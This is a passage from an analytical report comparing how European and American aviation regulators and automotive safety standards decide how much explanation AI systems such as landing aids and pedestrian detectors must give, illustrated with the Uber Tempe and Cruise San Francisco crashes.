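American aviation and road law has no general duty comparable to Articles 13 and 14, and no provision requiring regulators to take one into account. But an FAA rule on cockpit equipment in large aircraft requires the equipment's behaviour to be "predictable and unambiguous" and to let the crew intervene. EASA has an equivalent rule. Neither mentions AI, but both would apply to an AI landing aid in an airliner. Ordinary cockpit safety rules therefore give legal force to part of the pilot's need for explanation in both the United States and Europe.

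American carmakers certify their own vehicles, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can require a recall if it finds a safety defect. NHTSA also requires companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving. In October 2023 a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco struck a pedestrian after another car had knocked her into its path, then dragged her about six metres. Cruise left the dragging out of its first reports to NHTSA and later agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty. The reporting duty is an enforceable transparency requirement, but it covers what happened in a crash, not how the network reached its decision.

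The United States requires explanations for some decisions about individuals. Since the 1970s, lenders have had to give applicants the main reasons for refusing credit, either automatically or on request. The EU similarly grants a right to explanation for decisions about people, but the right does not cover the safety components of aircraft and cars.

The comparison suggests that general AI law has little effect on whether pilots are entitled to any information. It may have more effect on how far regulators go beyond that minimum, since the Commission has to consider Articles 13 and 14 even where no hazard analysis has shown a need for an explanation. This effect is hard to measure because manufacturers usually want to sell the same aircraft in Europe and the United States. If EASA required a fuller explanation than the FAA, a manufacturer might well include it in every cockpit, and American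 pilots would get it even though only European law required it.

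## What decides how much explanation aviation regulators ask for

EU law mostly lets aviation authorities decide which explanations an aircraft's AI has to provide. EASA's 2024 *Concept Paper* contains 19 objectives on explainability. Two scales determine which objectives apply and how strictly. One measures how much authority the AI has compared with its user, and the other how severe a failure would be.

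### Who decides, the person or the machine

EASA sorts AI systems into six levels. At level 1A the AI only improves the information a person receives, for instance by pointing out nearby aircraft to a pilot. At level 1B it also helps the person choose, for instance by recommending an airport to divert to, but the pilot still makes the decision.

At level 2A, the AI can act and make some decisions, while a person can check every decision and override every action. EASA's example is an AI that decides whether to continue or abort an automatic landing when the aircraft is near the ground. At level 2B, the AI has some authority of its own. For example, a virtual co-pilot might share the work with a single human pilot and discuss changes of plan in ordinary language.

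Level 3 gives the AI full authority. At 3A a person, such as an operator supervising a fleet of drones, can still step in when alerted. At 3B nobody is involved in the operation.

| Level | Who decides | Explanation EASA expects for the person using the system |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | The person | Nothing beyond existing rules on design |
| 1B | The person, with the AI's advice | Enough to support a decision |
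| 2A | The person, or the AI under close direction | Enough to work with the AI, including feedback on what it decides and does |
| 2B | The person and the AI together | Enough to negotiate and argue about a shared goal |
| 3A | The AI, unless the person steps in | Enough to know when and how to override it |
| 3B | The AI | None |

EASA reasons that as people hand more decisions to a machine, they become less aware of the logic behind those decisions, which can make the machine harder to work with and trust. The need for explanation therefore grows with the AI's authority, then disappears at level 3B because there is no user left to receive an explanation. The safety view predicts this, because on that view a person who can't act doesn't need an explanation. If a right to know set the demand, taking the pilot out of the aircraft would probably strengthen the passengers' claim to an explanation.

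At level 1A, EASA relies on the existing cockpit design rule, which requires equipment to help crews avoid errors and manage the ones they make. Air traffic control has no equivalent. EASA acknowledges that it has no existing requirement that covers the whole field and to which it could attach human factors rules for AI. An AI that checks a climbing aircraft's path for conflicts is also at level 1A, so the controller using it gets no new explanations and has less protection from existing rules than a pilot.

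### How severe a failure would be

EASA treats authority and severity as largely independent, so a level 1A display can be safety-critical. It considers explanations for engineers, certifiers and investigators necessary at every AI level, and expects severity to be the main influence on them. The assurance level determines whether a developer must meet an objective, must meet it with independent checking, or can choose whether to meet it.

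A critical traffic display could therefore require the manufacturer to explain a great deal to the certifier and nothing new to the pilot. This is only partly consistent with hazard analysis. The York engineers also consider what a person is still able to do, which is roughly what EASA's AI levels measure. But a display that shows traffic in the wrong place can mislead a pilot at any level, and an analyst using the York method would ask whether the pilot needs help noticing the error. EASA's levels are easier to apply than a full analysis of each hazard, but they don't distinguish one hazard from another.

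For now, EASA will consider supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, only up to assurance level C in aircraft. The limit for unsupervised learning, which uses unlabelled data, is level D. EASA says this is because methods for meeting some of the hardest objectives at the highest levels don't exist yet. It therefore doesn't yet accept the systems that would need the most thorough explanations.

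EASA also doesn't let designers use a common method of lowering assurance levels for items in the part of a system that contains machine learning, at least until it has more experience. If two independent components both have to fail before an accident can happen, designers can usually develop one of them to a lower level. An automatic landing function normally needs level A, but under this rule its neural network could drop to level C if it had a level A guard. Following Bloomfield and Rushby's advice would still make the aircraft safer, but because of EASA's restriction, a good guard wouldn't lower the network's assurance level or the amount of explanation that level requires.

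### The landing aid on both scales

The landing aid is one of EASA's use cases, and its AI level depends on how one describes it. A display that shows where the aircraft is relative to the correct descent path augments the pilot's information, which suggests level 1A. A display that helps the pilot decide whether to continue the approach suggests level 1B. EASA tells applicants to assume the higher level when in doubt. The choice matters because EASA asks for specific explanations to the pilot only from level 1B upwards.

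If the aid can also fly the approach through the autopilot, it belongs at level 2A or higher. A system's level is the highest it can reach, even if a particular pilot uses it only for advice.

Severity is harder to settle. Balduzzi and colleagues rate failures of the advisory version as Major, which leads to level C. EASA assumes failures could be as severe as Hazardous, which would normally mean level B in a large aircraft. Level B is above the current limit, although the rules for small aircraft are more lenient. A one-step disagreement about severity can therefore determine both whether EASA will consider an application and how much explanation it requires. The version that lands the aircraft by itself is ruled out for now.

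### Explanations for engineers and certifiers

The 19 objectives fall into these groups:

| Objectives | What EASA asks of the applicant |
|---|---|
| EXP-01 to 03 | Identify who other than the user needs explanations, what they need and which methods will supply it |
| EXP-04 | Have the system indicate how confident it is in its output |
| EXP-05 to 08 | Monitor inputs, outputs and confidence, and record the results |
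| EXP-09 | Record the data needed to explain the system's behaviour afterwards |
| EXP-10 to 17 | Give users explanations that are clear, relevant, timely and valid |
| EXP-18 and 19 | Train users to respond to the monitors, and warn them of unsafe conditions |

Under EXP-01 to 03, as in the York procedure, the developer identifies the recipients and their needs before choosing a method. But the needs come from learning assurance rather than directly from hazards. At a minimum, explanations should strengthen the link between inputs and outputs, reveal bias left in the model, and support the claim that the model has no unintended behaviour. On the Buochs approach, the landing aid relied more on the surroundings as the aircraft came closer, which is the sort of behaviour explanations should uncover.

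EASA distinguishes explanations of a whole model from explanations of one output. Valentin and colleagues' breakdown of their network's internal patterns is closer to the first kind, while blurring parts of an image explains one output. EASA suggests methods of both kinds, including saliency maps, but calls its list illustrative because the list applies mainly to networks that process images. EASA doesn't specify how good an explanation has to be, so two manufacturers could both follow EASA's procedure and give a certifier very different amounts of insight.

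EASA also considers explainability impractical without the confidence that learning assurance provides. For the landing aid, the developer would first have to show that the network finds runways reliably. Explanations then support that evidence but can't replace it. EASA asks for them as well because it accepts that learning assurance may not make a complex network transparent enough.

### Monitors and recordings

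Objectives EXP-04 to 09 cover confidence, monitoring and recording, and most of what they require isn't explanation in the usual sense. A monitor can detect that a camera image looks unlike the training images, but it can't show why the network put a runway corner in a particular place. A manufacturer could meet all six objectives with a network that nobody can interpret. EASA counts monitors as part of explainability, while supporters of the third view treat them as an alternative to explanations.

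EXP-05, one of the monitoring objectives, requires the system to check both the range and the distribution of its inputs. For instance, the landing aid might encounter snow-covered runways far more often than its training data would suggest, even though each runway is within its approved conditions. The error rate measured in testing might then no longer apply.

Airlines and other operators need the recordings covered by EXP-09 to check that they are using the system safely, and manufacturers need them to find out whether it behaves as expected in service. Investigators need them to reconstruct the sequence of inputs and outputs before an accident and any breakdown in communication between the AI and its user. EASA expects airborne systems to store the data in crashworthy memory that keeps it without power.

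The recording has to cover the whole AI-based system, including its conventional components, so it could also help an investigator trace a database error like the one on the Florida flight.

EASA intends the objective to support only official safety investigations, which aim to prevent further accidents and not to establish who was responsible. It treats judicial investigations as a separate kind and excludes them. A court might still obtain the recordings under other laws, but EASA didn't design the objective to answer bereaved families or prosecutors. This is among the clearest signs that safety determines what the objective requires.

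### Explanations for the person in the cockpit

The remaining objectives concern end users, such as pilots, controllers and maintenance engineers. Under EXP-10, the applicant works out which outputs need explaining. Under EXP-12, an explanation is relevant if it lets the user judge whether the AI's decision or action is appropriate. EASA suggests it could include the AI's goal, its usual way of reasoning, the circumstances it took into account and the sources of its data. A pilot using the landing aid might see which runway the system has identified ahead, and so notice if it is the wrong one.

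EASA's EXP-13 covers how much detail an explanation should give. It expects novices to need more detail than experts, and everyone to need less when time is short. These expectations can conflict, for example when an inexperienced private pilot meets low sun near the ground. A small aircraft descending normally at 90 knots loses about eight feet per second, so at 200 feet the pilot has roughly 25 seconds before reaching the ground, and must spend much of that time flying.

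EASA's partial solution is what it calls latent explainability, in which users learn during training how the system works and later use that knowledge to interpret what it does. TCAS crews do much the same when they follow a climb order whose logic they studied in a classroom. EASA also accepts that explaining a decision in real time may have no benefit when the situation is urgent, and that the explanation can come afterwards. So on timing, EASA is closer to the third view than its 19 objectives suggest.

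In other cases, the AI has to explain an action before taking it. For example, EASA wants an AI to inform the crew before it lowers the undercarriage, because the change affects how the aircraft flies. Under EXP-16, users should also be able to request more detail, and under EXP-14, they should be able to adjust the level of detail where the system allows it.

Trust complicates EXP-13. EASA expects a pilot who trusts the system to accept less detail than a sceptical one. But the trusting pilot may be more likely to miss a mistake, and under a separate objective, ET-02, applicants should avoid creating over-reliance. EASA also points out that an explanation warning of a malfunction won't increase trust, though it may be the explanation the pilot most needs.

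In objective EXP-17, EASA asks the applicant to ensure that each explanation is valid. This may be the most important objective for users, because a wrong explanation can make a wrong output more convincing. It is also one of the shortest, and EASA does not suggest how to meet it.

At level 2B, EASA asks for more explanation in its teamwork objectives. In a complex situation, the AI should recognise when the user's strategy could be better, argue for an alternative and be able to accept a refusal. If something goes wrong, it should share its diagnosis, including the root cause. Explanation is part of the AI's job here because it can't be a good co-pilot without giving reasons, even when there is no emergency.

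### What extra protection can replace

The best evidence that safety sets EASA's demand for explainability is SRM-01, an objective outside the explainability group. Under SRM-01, the applicant checks whether the explainability and learning assurance objectives have been covered well enough. If not, the applicant can add protection, such as a monitor that shuts off the AI and hands over to a conventional backup. EASA's stated reason is that it may not always be possible to open the "AI black box".

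This nearly passes the substitution test, since EASA accepts something other than an explanation. But EASA lets added protection make up only for partial coverage, and it doesn't state how much explanation a developer can leave out. The developer also considers protection only after planning the explainability work, whereas Bloomfield and Rushby would start with the guard. EASA seems to accept substitutes because explanation methods fall short, not because a good monitor makes explanations unnecessary.

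A monitor that checks the landing aid's outputs contributes to explainability under EXP-06, and an applicant might count it again as the protection that compensates for weak explainability. EASA says this protection may have to be independent of the AI, but a certifier would still need to check whether the applicant had added any protection beyond that monitor.

EASA doesn't allow added protection to compensate for gaps in the safety, security or ethics assessments. The ethics assessment includes a transparency duty, ET-05, under which users should know that they are interacting with AI. This duty doesn't extend to passengers. A backup system can make up for not explaining the guidance, but not for failing to tell the pilot that it comes from AI. EASA therefore treats explainability largely as a means to safety, and disclosure as a firmer requirement.

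That firmer status may not last. *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, a set of slides by Waller from late 2025, shows the item on interaction with AI moving from the ethics objectives to the explainability objectives. If the rule on added protection stayed the same, a developer could in theory offer a monitor in place of disclosure. EASA presumably doesn't intend this, since people can't learn from a monitor that they are dealing with AI.

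### Where the demand came from

The best evidence for the transparency view is where EASA's demand came from. In the 2024 document, EASA calls explainability "a key property that any safety-related AI-based system should possess", without naming a hazard. EASA had already made explainability one of the main building blocks of its first AI roadmap of February 2020, less than a year after the EU's expert group published its ethics guidelines. In its *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap 2.0* (2023), EASA states that its strategy embraces those guidelines. It also adapted the group's self-assessment checklist to aviation, including the questions on transparency.

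The timing doesn't prove that the guidelines caused the demand. EASA set up its AI task force in October 2018, before the guidelines existed. It also gives an engineering reason for concern about opaque models, since they are harder to verify than rule-based software. Even its most general statement covers only safety-related systems, whereas a general principle of transparency would also apply to an airline's ticket pricing.

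EASA's later changes to the explainability building block support the safety view. Its 2023 roadmap no longer lists explainability as a separate block, and the agency now divides the subject between two broader ones. Explanations for engineers, certifiers and investigators moved to the block on AI assurance, alongside learning assurance. Explanations for users became part of human factors, the study of how people work with equipment. So even if a general principle prompted the demand for explainability, engineers and human factors specialists now decide what it requires.

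EASA requires the ethics assessment in full for every application, whereas the depth of the work on AI assurance and human factors can vary with authority and severity. We would expect a uniform requirement like this if transparency principles set the demand for explainability, but the detailed explanation objectives are in the parts that vary.

### From guidance to rules

EASA can refer to its guidance when setting conditions for a particular certification project, although the guidance isn't binding in general. According to the 2023 roadmap, EASA had begun to do so. An applicant in such a project may therefore have to meet a demand for explanation that no law yet imposes on competitors.

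NPA 2025-07 would lead to general rules, and EASA acknowledges that the AI Act is the formal reason for it. In comments for Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA explained that it classifies systems by their level of authority and also uses safety impact to adjust assurance requirements. The 2024 document also uses authority and severity, so the AI Act doesn't seem to have changed the criteria.

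EASA also told Halldale that explainability and human-centred design are key to ensuring that operators understand a system's limits and can safely intervene, which is a safety reason for explainability. The 2024 document focused more on trust and on how well people and AI work together, which affect both safety and whether people want to use the product.

The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, takes a stricter view. It told Halldale that "black box" systems, whose processing nobody can understand or track, are unsuitable for uses such as aircraft and air traffic control. It argues that AI should meet the same standards as any other critical component, and that people must be able to examine it after a failure and improve it. These are also mainly safety arguments, but they leave less room than SRM-01 for using a monitor instead of understanding the system. The association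 also wants humans to remain the sole decision-makers, so it has a professional interest in limiting what AI may do.

EASA plans to follow this proposal with a second one that connects the general framework to existing aviation rules. The details that matter for the landing aid, such as what its display has to show, may depend on the second proposal.

In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a draft third issue of the *Concept Paper*, open for comment until 12 August. The draft covers level 3 in detail for the first time and extends the guidance to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and to symbolic AI, which reasons from explicit knowledge.

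| | 2024 *Concept Paper* | NPA 2025-07 | 2026 draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Guidance | Proposed detailed specifications | Draft guidance |
| AI levels | Objectives for levels 1 and 2, with an outline of level 3 | Classification by authority, then safety impact | Levels 0 to 3 |
| What it adds on explanation | The 19 objectives | A link to the AI Act's high-risk requirements | Oversight when the user is remote or absent |

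*When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on the draft's opening chapters, reports that EASA still separates explanations for users from those for engineers, certifiers and investigators. EASA has also added a level 0 for AI that processes information in the background without interacting directly with a user.

The blog post describes oversight for level 3 either by a remote person, who can intervene when the system raises an alert, or by an independent "operational oversight system", which can take over the human's monitoring role. Both are meant to satisfy the AI Act's requirement for human oversight. In the second case, information about the AI's decisions would go to another machine, much like the lorry outline that a conventional program could check against radar. The law would still require oversight, but no user would need an explanation.

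The draft would also let EASA lower an AI's required assurance level by one step if the AI demonstrably makes operations safer overall, though not for the most catastrophic failures or below a set minimum. Because the explanations required for engineers and certifiers depend mainly on severity, a manufacturer could have to explain less about a system that prevents more accidents. A hazard analyst might accept this, but someone who believes people are owed reasons would find it hard to see why a good safety record should reduce that obligation.

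In a September paper for aviation authorities in Asia and the Pacific, EASA (2026) writes that explanation should be "fit for the safety and operational context". In its table of questions authorities could ask applicants, explanations appear only in the row on the human role, alongside alerts, override and training. For the authority's own needs, EASA mentions expertise, documentation, audit access and test evidence. The questions are only a starting point for discussion, but they suggest that regulators may rely less on explanations of the network than the 2024 objectives imply.

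In the same paper's example from outside the cockpit, an AI tool may not itself need approval if an organisation fully and independently verifies its output, but it does if people rely on the output without checking it. In this case EASA adjusts its demands to how much people depend on the AI, which is close to the third view.

### The FAA and the industry standard

The FAA's roadmap for AI safety assurance, published in July 2024, sets out principles and plans but has nothing comparable to EASA's list of explainability objectives. The FAA wants to work within the existing aviation system, introduce AI gradually, begin with lower-risk uses and draw on industry standards. The roadmap separates AI that is fixed before approval from AI that keeps learning in service, because repeated changes would undermine the evidence for the approval.

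The FAA also warns against describing AI as if it were a person, because this can obscure who is responsible. EASA shares some of this concern and refers to an AI's "situation representation" rather than its awareness. But EASA's level 2B still envisions an AI teammate that argues for its position. A regulator that sees AI strictly as a tool has less reason to ask for that kind of explanation.

The difference between the authorities may matter less if they accept the same industry standard. SAE International and EUROCAE, which write aviation standards, began jointly developing one for machine learning in 2019, called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. EASA described it as work in progress in 2024, and Waller's slides still listed the working group among EASA's partners in late 2025.

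EASA plans to draw on such standards for ways to meet its own objectives, including those for which it now suggests only examples. If both authorities accepted the standard, a manufacturer could prepare one set of evidence for Europe and the United States. The committee that wrote the standard would then strongly influence how much a certifier learns about the network. It would have less influence over what the pilot sees, which depends on cockpit rules and on what a pilot has time to use.

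## What decides how much explanation car safety standards ask for

For AI, carmakers work mainly from three standards of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), and they have nothing like EASA's 19 explainability objectives. ISO 26262 deals with faults, such as a processor that stops responding. ISO 21448 deals with systems that have no fault but still aren't good enough, such as a camera system that can't make out a pedestrian at dusk. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adapts both to AI. All three start from how to avoid accidents and bring in explanation only later, as one possible kind of evidence.

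### From a hazard to a requirement

Under ISO 26262, engineers rate each hazardous event by how badly it could injure someone (severity, S1 to S3), how often the situation arises (exposure, E1 to E4) and how hard it would be for the people involved to avoid the harm (controllability, C1 to C3). These ratings determine the assurance level, called the automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), which runs from A to D. Below A, normal quality management (QM) is enough. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the rating table, in which the level depends on the sum of the three class numbers. A sum of 10 gives D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B, 7 gives A, and anything lower gives QM.

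Suppose a fault stops an emergency braking system from detecting a pedestrian in a town. Illustrative ratings are S3 for severity because the pedestrian could die, E4 for exposure because the situation is common, and C1 for controllability because the driver can usually brake. These add up to 8, which gives level B. In a robo-taxi nobody can brake, so controllability becomes C3, the total rises to 10 and the level becomes D, even if the detector is identical. The assessor therefore needs more evidence when there is no driver. EASA rates the AI's authority and the severity of failure separately, whereas ISO 26262 includes the driver's ability to intervene in a single grade.

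But in most cases where a car misses a pedestrian, the network probably has no fault and is running exactly as its developers built it. ISO 21448 covers these cases. As Burton notes, it requires each safety goal to have a numerical criterion for acceptable risk, which engineers can then divide among parts of the car such as perception. According to Abbaspour and colleagues, the criterion might be that the car is no riskier than a competent human driver, or that its benefits outweigh any new risks.

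Abbaspour and colleagues show how ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 can lead to different conclusions about the same hazard. They consider a feature that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways. If the car is on a similar road next to the motorway and locates itself incorrectly, it may offer the feature where it isn't safe to use. Under ISO 26262, they rate this hazard S2 for severity, E2 for exposure and C2 for controllability, a total of 6, or QM (quality management), because the driver is responsible for using the feature only on suitable roads. Under ISO 21448, the same severity and controllability ratings mean that engineers must assess the remaining risk.

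Abbaspour and colleagues point out that the driver may not know which roads are suitable. A York engineer might derive an explanation need from this, requiring that the driver be able to tell, before letting go of the wheel, whether the car has identified the right road. Abbaspour and colleagues instead choose a technical safeguard, requiring the car to combine satellite positioning, camera and radar, and to alert the driver and slow down if its confidence that it is on a suitable road falls below 0.80. The driver learns that something is wrong but not why, and the safety argument doesn't depend on the driver knowing why.

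ISO/PAS 8800 applies when engineers assign a safety requirement to an AI component, but it doesn't always need to be used with ISO 21448. A network that estimates the charge in an electric car's battery doesn't use cameras or radar to detect road conditions, so *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) applies only ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 8800 to it.

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), does not cover hazard analysis, which engineers must already have done for the whole vehicle. *What's Really Different with AI?* (2025) describes this as a precondition for starting work on the AI. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) argues that the precondition isn't met for Level 3 cars, which drive themselves but can ask a human to take over. For these cars, it argues, the existing standards don't break an acceptable risk for the vehicle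 down into error rates for the AI component. If that is right, hazard analysis can show that the detector matters, but not how good it has to be or how much any explanation has to contribute.

### Where explainability comes in

ISO/PAS 8800 describes properties of AI systems that developers can use to support a safety claim. ISO took them from a longer list, which includes robustness, reliability and explainability, in its general AI terminology standard, ISO/IEC 22989. ISO/PAS 8800 discusses the properties in detail in an "informative" annex, which contains advice and no requirements. Developers choose the properties that suit their argument.

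Abbaspour and colleagues chose robustness, reliability and fairness as requirements for the hands-off feature, but not explainability. They call their list a proof of concept and say that further requirements may apply. They also use "fairness" in an unusual sense, to require that the system be about equally accurate on urban, suburban and rural roads. The requirement doesn't cover groups of people.

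The August 2024 ISO draft also includes explanation methods as tools for building a better model. Another informative annex lists saliency maps and "interpretable latent features", internal signals that a person can make sense of, among measures for safer training. The same list includes adding more varied training data and calibrating the model's confidence. An engineer can thus choose to use a saliency map much as they might choose to collect more pictures of rain.

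ISO 21448 gives interpretability a more definite role. According to Fresz and colleagues, it recommends analysing the interpretability of machine-learning software to show that decisions rest on relevant data rather than artefacts, such as a quirk of the training images. Developers can use the result as a pass/fail criterion. For example, a detector might fail if saliency maps showed it responding mainly to the zebra crossing in more than 1% of test images.

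However, this is only a recommendation. *AI and Functional Safety* (Simkin, 2023) places the standard's guidance on machine learning in Annex D.2, and the contents list of ISO (2022) marks Annex D as informative. A developer could also pursue the same aim without a saliency map, by pasting the same pedestrians onto hundreds of different backgrounds and checking whether the detector still finds them. This would test whether the background matters without anyone interpreting the network.

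### A pedestrian detector, step by step

Richard Hawkins of the University of York (2025) takes a stop-sign detector through the ISO/PAS 8800 process in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, a worked example published by the British standards body BSI. The same steps apply to a pedestrian detector, and *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) supplies most of the details for that case. SMIRK is an emergency braking system that exists only in a simulator. The simulated car travels on a country road in clear daylight at up to 70 km/h, with no more than one pedestrian present at a time.

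Borg and colleagues identified two hazards. The car might fail to detect a pedestrian, which is likely to be fatal, though the driver can still brake. It might also brake for something that isn't a pedestrian, which they call ghost braking. This can also be fatal because a car behind may run into the braking car, and the driver has almost no chance to prevent it.

The engineers then need to set a maximum miss rate for the detector. Hawkins bases this on how many misses the vehicle's safety analysis allows per 1,000 miles and how many stop signs the car will pass in that distance. As an invented example, if a car may miss one pedestrian per million miles and meets 1,000 in its path over that distance, its detector may miss at most one in 1,000.

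The camera captures each pedestrian in many images, so the engineers also have to convert this into a requirement on individual images. SMIRK's detector is allowed to miss a pedestrian within 50 metres in at most 7% of images. The camera supplies ten images a second, and if errors in successive images were independent, the chance of missing the same person five times in a row would be 0.07⁵, or less than two in a million.

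Successive images are almost identical, though, so a detector that misses someone once may well miss them again. In the worst case, the chance of five misses in a row is still 7%. One way to tell which case applies is to find out why the detector misses people. Borg and colleagues instead require that, in 99% of five-image sequences, the detector misses a pedestrian at most once. They can check this without knowing the cause of any miss.

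To limit ghost braking, Borg and colleagues allow false detections in at most 0.1% of images. This could mean 36 false alarms an hour if SMIRK looked for pedestrians in every image, but it looks only when the radar has detected an object that the car would hit within four seconds. Further checks, which they call a safety cage, then reject images unlike the training data and detections that make no physical sense, such as a flying pedestrian.

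The next steps are data, training and verification. Hawkins used about 52,000 images of German roads for a car meant for Britain, and removed the German signs that British drivers never see. The network might still rely on other features of German roadsides, which a saliency map or a test on British roads might reveal. He wanted the detector to be no worse than a competent human driver in fog, and used testing and formal verification to find out how much haze it could tolerate.

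No step in Hawkins's example requires an explanation of the network. Some of the requirements he quotes from ISO/PAS 8800 nevertheless leave room for one. Detailed requirements have to trace either to the safety requirements the AI system started with or to the possible causes of its weaknesses. Verification has to give confidence that the system has no unintended functions or properties. In each case the recipient is an engineer or assessor:

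| Step | What somebody needs to know | How an explanation could help | What could replace it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refining requirements | Engineers: what causes the misses | By showing what the missed pedestrians have in common | Sorting misses by distance, clothing and light |
| Preparing data | Engineers: whether the images are suitable | By revealing a reliance on the background | More varied images and tests in new places |
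| Verification | Assessor: whether there is unintended behaviour | By showing that the detector responds to the person | Changed backgrounds and proofs of robustness |
| Operation | Engineers: why a car failed on the road | By narrowing down the cause | A runtime monitor, which limits the harm but doesn't find the cause |

*Taming Silent Failures* (2025) describes a monitor of this kind, which checks an AI component against formal specifications and puts the car into a safe state if the component fails. It also keeps a log that links each alarm to a safety goal. An engineer would learn from the log which requirement the component had broken, but would still have to work out why.

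Drivers don't appear in the table. SMIRK has no display for them, and Borg and colleagues give usability a low priority. They give interpretability a medium priority and name the assessor as the person who has to understand the models. Yet the models "do not actively explain their outputs", and none of the 34 items of evidence in the safety case is an explanation of the network.

This supports the narrower reading of Borg's earlier paper, "Explainability First!", which is that assessors don't have to understand the network itself. The evidence is limited, however, because no authority has had to approve SMIRK, and Borg and colleagues warn against using it in a real vehicle.

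The ethical principle of fairness did influence SMIRK. Borg and colleagues cite the EU expert group's ethics guidelines when they require training data that represent both sexes and different ages. Their simulator offered little variety, since all its road workers were men and all its children were boys. They also limited the detector to upright pedestrians, so the requirements do not cover wheelchair users. The safety cage, which reduces ghost braking without needing any explanation, might even add to the risk for wheelchair users and others missing from the training data by rejecting their images as unfamiliar. These people could learn about this risk from a published list of the system's limits, but would be unlikely to learn about it from a saliency map.

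### The next version

ISO/PAS 8800 is a "publicly available specification", which ISO can publish faster than a full standard. ISO now lists it for revision as an International Standard. ISO had also planned another specification, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence — Part 2*, but abandoned it in March 2026. Earlier that month, *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2* had entered ISO's system as a proposal for a full standard.

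By October 2026, ISO had registered two parts of *Road Vehicles — AI Safety* as projects. Part 1 will define terms and concepts, and Part 2 will contain general requirements for any kind of AI. Later parts can add detail for particular methods such as machine learning. Registration comes before a committee draft, so ISO had not yet adopted a successor to the 2024 document, which still applies. If the committee wants to turn advice on interpretability into a requirement, a later part on machine learning seems the likelier place, because Part 2 has to suit systems that don't use neural networks.

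Two technical reports, both begun in June 2026, are also in progress. The German standards body DIN lists them as *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases* and *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety*. The second could matter more for explanation, because without an agreed measure of explanation quality, assessors have little basis for rejecting a poor explanation.

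### Safety cases and UN rules

UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, covers the safety of autonomous vehicles as a whole. It calls for a safety case and lists many things developers should consider, but leaves the design and most of the choice of evidence to them. An independent assessor checks the result and has to be able to follow the argument that the car is safe, which isn't the same as following the network's reasoning.

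Developers also have to choose measurements that would show if part of the argument were false. For example, if the safety case claims that the detector misses one pedestrian in 1,000 and the fleet's records show one in 300, the claim fails, and the company has to find out what went wrong. UL 4600 therefore creates a need for explanation when a claim fails, even if nobody needed one to approve the car.

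UL 4600 and the ISO standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding. UN vehicle regulations bind the countries that apply them, which include the EU's members, Britain and Japan but not the United States. Regulation 157, from 2020, covers systems that keep a car in its lane without the driver's constant attention. It requires a recorder that logs when the system switches on or off, prompts the driver to take over, or starts an emergency manoeuvre. These entries help establish whether the person or the system was driving, but they don't show why the system acted as it did.

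In January 2026 the UN working party on automated vehicles adopted a draft of a broader regulation for automated driving. The draft requires manufacturers to have a safety management system, present a safety case, monitor their cars in service, report safety problems to the authorities and fit data recorders. The working party sent it to the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, which was due to vote in June. A new UN regulation cannot enter into force until at least six months after countries receive formal notice of it, so the draft's requirements could not bind manufacturers during 2026.

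The draft is closer to the safety view than to the transparency view. The safety case and most of the reports go to authorities, whose job is to keep dangerous cars off the road. The draft gives an injured pedestrian no general right to learn how the network reached its decision, and neither does EU AI law.

### Tempe

A recorder supplies evidence for an explanation, but someone who knows how the system works still has to interpret the data and explain the result in terms the recipient can understand. The investigation of Elaine Herzberg's death in Tempe shows what this involves.

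The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents to prevent new ones, published its findings in November 2019. Uber's car first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before it hit her as she pushed a bicycle across the road. The system classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time the classification changed, it ignored her earlier positions when predicting her path, so it repeatedly failed to predict that she was walking into the car's path. Uber's designers had also not accounted for people crossing the road away from a pedestrian crossing.

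The system recognised the danger 1.2 seconds before impact, then delayed braking for one second because Uber wanted to avoid ghost braking, or emergency braking for false alarms. This delay made missing a pedestrian more dangerous. An alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact, far too late for the test driver, who had been looking at her phone.

The log recorded only a series of changing labels. Investigators could use it to explain the crash once they knew what the software did after each change and why it delayed braking. Both were design decisions that engineers could describe in words. A saliency map might have shown why the network classified Herzberg as a vehicle, but with that error corrected, the software would still have delayed braking and lacked the missing provision for pedestrians.

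The investigators could see the changing labels because Uber's system identified objects first and planned a path afterwards. Some newer driving systems use a single large network to turn camera images into a planned path. Such a network may not produce labels that a recorder could store unless its developers add outputs for them. Investigators would then depend much more on methods for explaining the network itself.

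The NTSB named the driver's inattention as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and poor supervision of its drivers among the contributing factors. Much of the explanation it sought therefore concerned people and management. Porter and colleagues call this kind of explanation assurance transparency, and in this case it directly served safety.

The NTSB gave the fullest account of what the car did, but it doesn't decide who is to blame, and its report was of limited use to the bereaved family. American law doesn't allow parties to use the report as evidence in a civil suit for damages, and the family settled with Uber within two weeks of the crash, long before the findings came out. The test driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received probation.

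### San Francisco

Cruise had good recordings of its 2023 crash and knew within hours that its robotaxi had dragged the pedestrian. The car stopped after hitting her but wrongly classified the collision as a side impact. It then tried to pull over, as it would after a minor collision. Cruise later recalled 950 vehicles to change this behaviour.

A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company met with regulators the next day. Cruise's representatives tried to play the full video at these meetings, but poor internet connections interrupted it at some of them. The representatives had decided to rely on the video and didn't mention the dragging. Some of the people watching never learned the most important fact in the video, which is a good reason not to treat a recording as an explanation.

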